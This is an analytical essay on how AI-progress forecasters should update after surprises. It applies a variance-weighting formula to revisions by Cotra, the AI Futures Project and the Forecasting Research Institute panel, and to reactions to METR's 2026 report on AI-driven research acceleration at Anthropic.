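A residual may come more from errors in how the forecast was made than from unexpected AI progress. If the forecaster knows what the error was, they should correct it and run the forecast again. For example, the 2025 survey's starting figure for revenue was partly out of date. A respondent who learned this afterwards should have corrected the figure before changing any belief about how fast revenue grows.

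When the cause of a surprise is unknown, a record of past misses helps. Suppose a forecaster always states a standard deviation of 3 points, and four releases in a row beat the forecast by 5, 4, 7 and 4 points. Four misses in the same direction happen by chance one time in eight, so the direction alone proves little. But the average miss is 5 points, and by chance alone the average of four misses would normally be within about 3 points of zero.

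The weighting formula also applies here. If the forecaster thought beforehand that any constant bias had a standard deviation of 3 points, the weight on the average miss is 9/(9 + 9/4) = 0.8. The next forecast should move up by 4 points, and its standard deviation should widen from 3 to 3.3 because the size of the bias is still uncertain. A forecaster who kept the centre unchanged would need a standard deviation of more than 5 to cover misses like these.

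If the four misses had been +12, −1, +8 and +1, their average would still be 5, but their standard deviation would be about 6 points. The weight would fall to 0.5, so the next forecast should move up by only 2.5 points, and its standard deviation should more than double, to 6.4.

A forecaster shouldn't respond to the same misses by both raising the estimated rate and adding a full correction for bias, because that counts them twice. A correction learned on one measure also may not apply to another. Cotra's 2025 forecasts were too high on most benchmarks and too low on revenue, and early in 2026 she was too low on time horizons, so no constant correction would have fixed all three.

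### Cotra's revision of March 2026

Cotra's January median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. After METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra guessed that the end-of-2026 figure would be over 100 hours, which is more than two doublings above the January median.

The formula supports a much smaller change. Opus 4.6 was 0.85 doublings above the path to her January median. If all her uncertainty was about the growth rate, its standard deviation was only 0.15 doublings by the release date, compared with a measurement error of about 0.6. The surprise then gets a weight of 0.06, which raises the year-end median to about 29 hours. Treating her uncertainty as a series of unpredictable jumps gives 28 hours. This result alone would justify 100 hours only if METR had measured the horizon to within about 13%. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein stressing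 how noisy the actual measurement was.

Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally and had other evidence. AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game, each of which would take people weeks or months. These tasks were unusually well specified, but the agents did better on them than their measured horizons suggested.

Cotra also argued that longer projects are easier to divide. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to split between several people, but a month-long project divides fairly well, and a project of several years nearly always does. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage the others and make progress on projects of any size. Measured horizons would then start to grow faster than exponentially. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

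Her forecast of 100 hours depends on that argument or a similar one, because the 2025 pace of one doubling every 135 days would raise the horizon from 12 hours in February to only about 65 hours by the end of December. The two forecasts also concern slightly different quantities. In January she predicted the longest horizon anyone would report, and in March she predicted the horizon METR would find if it could build tasks long enough to measure it.

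She nevertheless kept her probability that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of the year at 10%. After January, other forecasters had told her that this seemed a bit high. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that it now felt about right again, so the surprise seems to have offset their advice.

Whether her 10% chance of full automation is consistent with her new horizon forecast depends on how closely the two are related. If they had a correlation of 0.5 on bell-curve scales, revising the horizon forecast from 24 to 100 hours should have raised the 10% to nearly 50%, while the formula's smaller revision would have raised it to about 13%. Leaving the 10% almost unchanged therefore implies that she thought software horizons had little bearing on full automation that year. This roughly matches her stated view that research judgement and creativity would be the harder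 part.

In August, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she was not mechanically raising her probabilities of extreme milestones, partly because people she respected had called her January forecasts somewhat too bullish. If she already suspected they were right, she would have needed some evidence of faster progress just to return to her published numbers.

### The AI Futures Project's revision of April 2026

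The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach the "Automated Coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Part of the reason was METR's new set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, which made past progress look faster. A new benchmark version can justify revising an estimate of the rate of progress, but it isn't evidence that AI has sped up. Costa compared the two versions and found that one doubling on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones. Dividing Lifland's earlier doubling time of 5.5 months by 1.2 gives about 4.6 months, very close to his new figure of 4.5. Given the uncertainty in Costa's estimate, the result could be anywhere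 from 4.0 to 5.4 months, so new models may also have contributed, but the change of version could explain nearly all of the revision.

If new tasks stretch the horizon scale, the horizon a forecaster requires for Automated Coder should lengthen too. Combining the faster doubling time from the new tasks with the target set on the old ones brings the forecast date forward even if nothing about AI has changed.

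Kokotajlo instead lowered his target from an 80% horizon of three years to one year, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant doubling time of four months, that brings the date forward by about six months. Opus 4.6 is also one of the new data points and is reflected in the faster doubling time. A forecaster can use one model in several places if each use draws on different evidence, such as its score in one place and its usefulness in daily work in another. Otherwise the forecaster counts the same surprise more than once.

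The group had another reason, which shows how much the direction of an update depends on the baseline. In February the AI Futures Project had found progress running at about 65% of the pace in its scenario *AI 2027*. Even at that pace, Automated Coder would arrive in 2028, earlier than Kokotajlo's median at the time. Greenblatt instead moved his dates later in August 2025, although his post for Redwood Research estimated that progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate.

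Extending the 65% pace to later years gives the measured pace a weight of 1. The group's preliminary estimate had risen to 75% by July, so the 65% figure was too uncertain to justify that weight.

### SWE-bench and the expert panel

Epoch AI's review of the 2025 survey argued that forecasters as a group should not update much on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was 7 points below the median forecast, a miss that might have been chance. The formula supports this, because most respondents' 80% intervals included the SWE-bench score and the other benchmark results were, on average, above the median forecasts. In log-odds, the SWE-bench result was 0.55 below the median forecast, while Cybench was 1.03 above, OSWorld 0.57 above and FrontierMath almost exactly on it. The four results averaged 0.27 above, so lowering a general estimate of AI progress because of SWE-bench would have meant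 ignoring the other three.

According to the review, individuals might still have reason to update. Someone who gave a narrow range around 95% had a much larger standardised residual than the group. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to make more aggressive benchmark forecasts, so the miss gave some of them more reason to update.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel slightly changed a much longer-range forecast. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, members assigned probabilities to different levels of AI impact on society by 2040, on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public.

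Small changes are reasonable because nine months of faster benchmark progress is weak evidence about society in 2040, which also depends on regulation, adoption and many other factors. It also makes sense that superforecasters changed their forecasts more than experts did, since their earlier forecasts were lower and the same news surprised them more.

Individual answers changed far more than the averages. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, about 40 (15%) raised their answer by more than one level and about 29 (11%) lowered it by more than one. Chance could easily produce that difference. Some of these people presumably changed their minds, but others may have answered a vague question differently the second time. The institute could tell the two apart by asking a few members the same question twice within a week.

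### One surprise with several explanations

In November 2026, several forecasters revised their forecasts more in response to a report than to any model release that year. The report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on unusually deep access to the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

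In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) called the report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a probability of less than 4% to a factor that high by November, so the surprisal was more than 4.6 bits. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that AI would surpass human AI researchers before 2029. The whole group now expected it in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

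After the surprise, they kept the old model but used only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median of February 2027. They also looked into why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. That makes the February date less reliable, because a model that assigned so little probability to what had already happened may also be wrong about what comes next. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

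Matching the model to 1.7 also treats an uncertain estimate as exact. If the old model's median was a factor of 1.2 and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is an 80% interval, METR's estimate gets a weight of about 0.27 on a logarithmic scale, and the revised estimate is only about 1.3. Reading the range as a 95% interval gives 1.4. However, METR's figure is a considered judgement that may already allow for doubts about the data, so discounting it again could count those doubts twice. Outsiders can't settle this without the redacted evidence.

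If several causes could explain a surprise, the forecaster should divide it among them in proportion to the variance, or uncertainty, of the forecast for each. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, applies this reasoning to the feedback loop in which better AI does more research and so produces better AI. Progress may have sped up because AI contributed more research labour than expected, or because a given research effort produced more progress than expected. Someone who doubts that AI labour was responsible must raise their estimate of how productive research is. For example, if a forecaster's standard deviations for the two causes are 0.3 and 0.2 on a logarithmic scale, labour gets 69% of the surprise. If the forecaster was more certain about labour, with a standard deviation of 0.1, it gets 20%.

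*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds another cause, growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a large part of the explanation, but had not ruled out this. Tadepalli expects Anthropic to have increased its experimental compute because more productive researchers can make use of more experiments. In a model he borrows from Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI.

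Tadepalli also doubts the size of the labour effect. Cotra had reasoned that doubling overall progress would require AI to speed up researchers' work by perhaps 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff reported in informal polls. He calculates that even a factor of 7 would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such a trade, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which he converts to a factor of about 1.3. The surveys covered different companies, so the gap may be partly real, but the conclusion depends heavily on how people report their own productivity.

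The forum comment *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's scores fit a one-off jump with the Mythos model followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller change in slope would give forecasters less acceleration to project forward.

Even a forecaster who accepts the whole acceleration need not move every later date by the same amount. Tadepalli points out that many people with long timelines already thought AI might automate AI research fairly soon, but expected progress to slow afterwards because other fields lack the data AI would need to master them. METR's report concerns research at one AI company, so it gives them reason to expect automated AI research earlier, but little reason to change their estimate of how long the steps after that would take.
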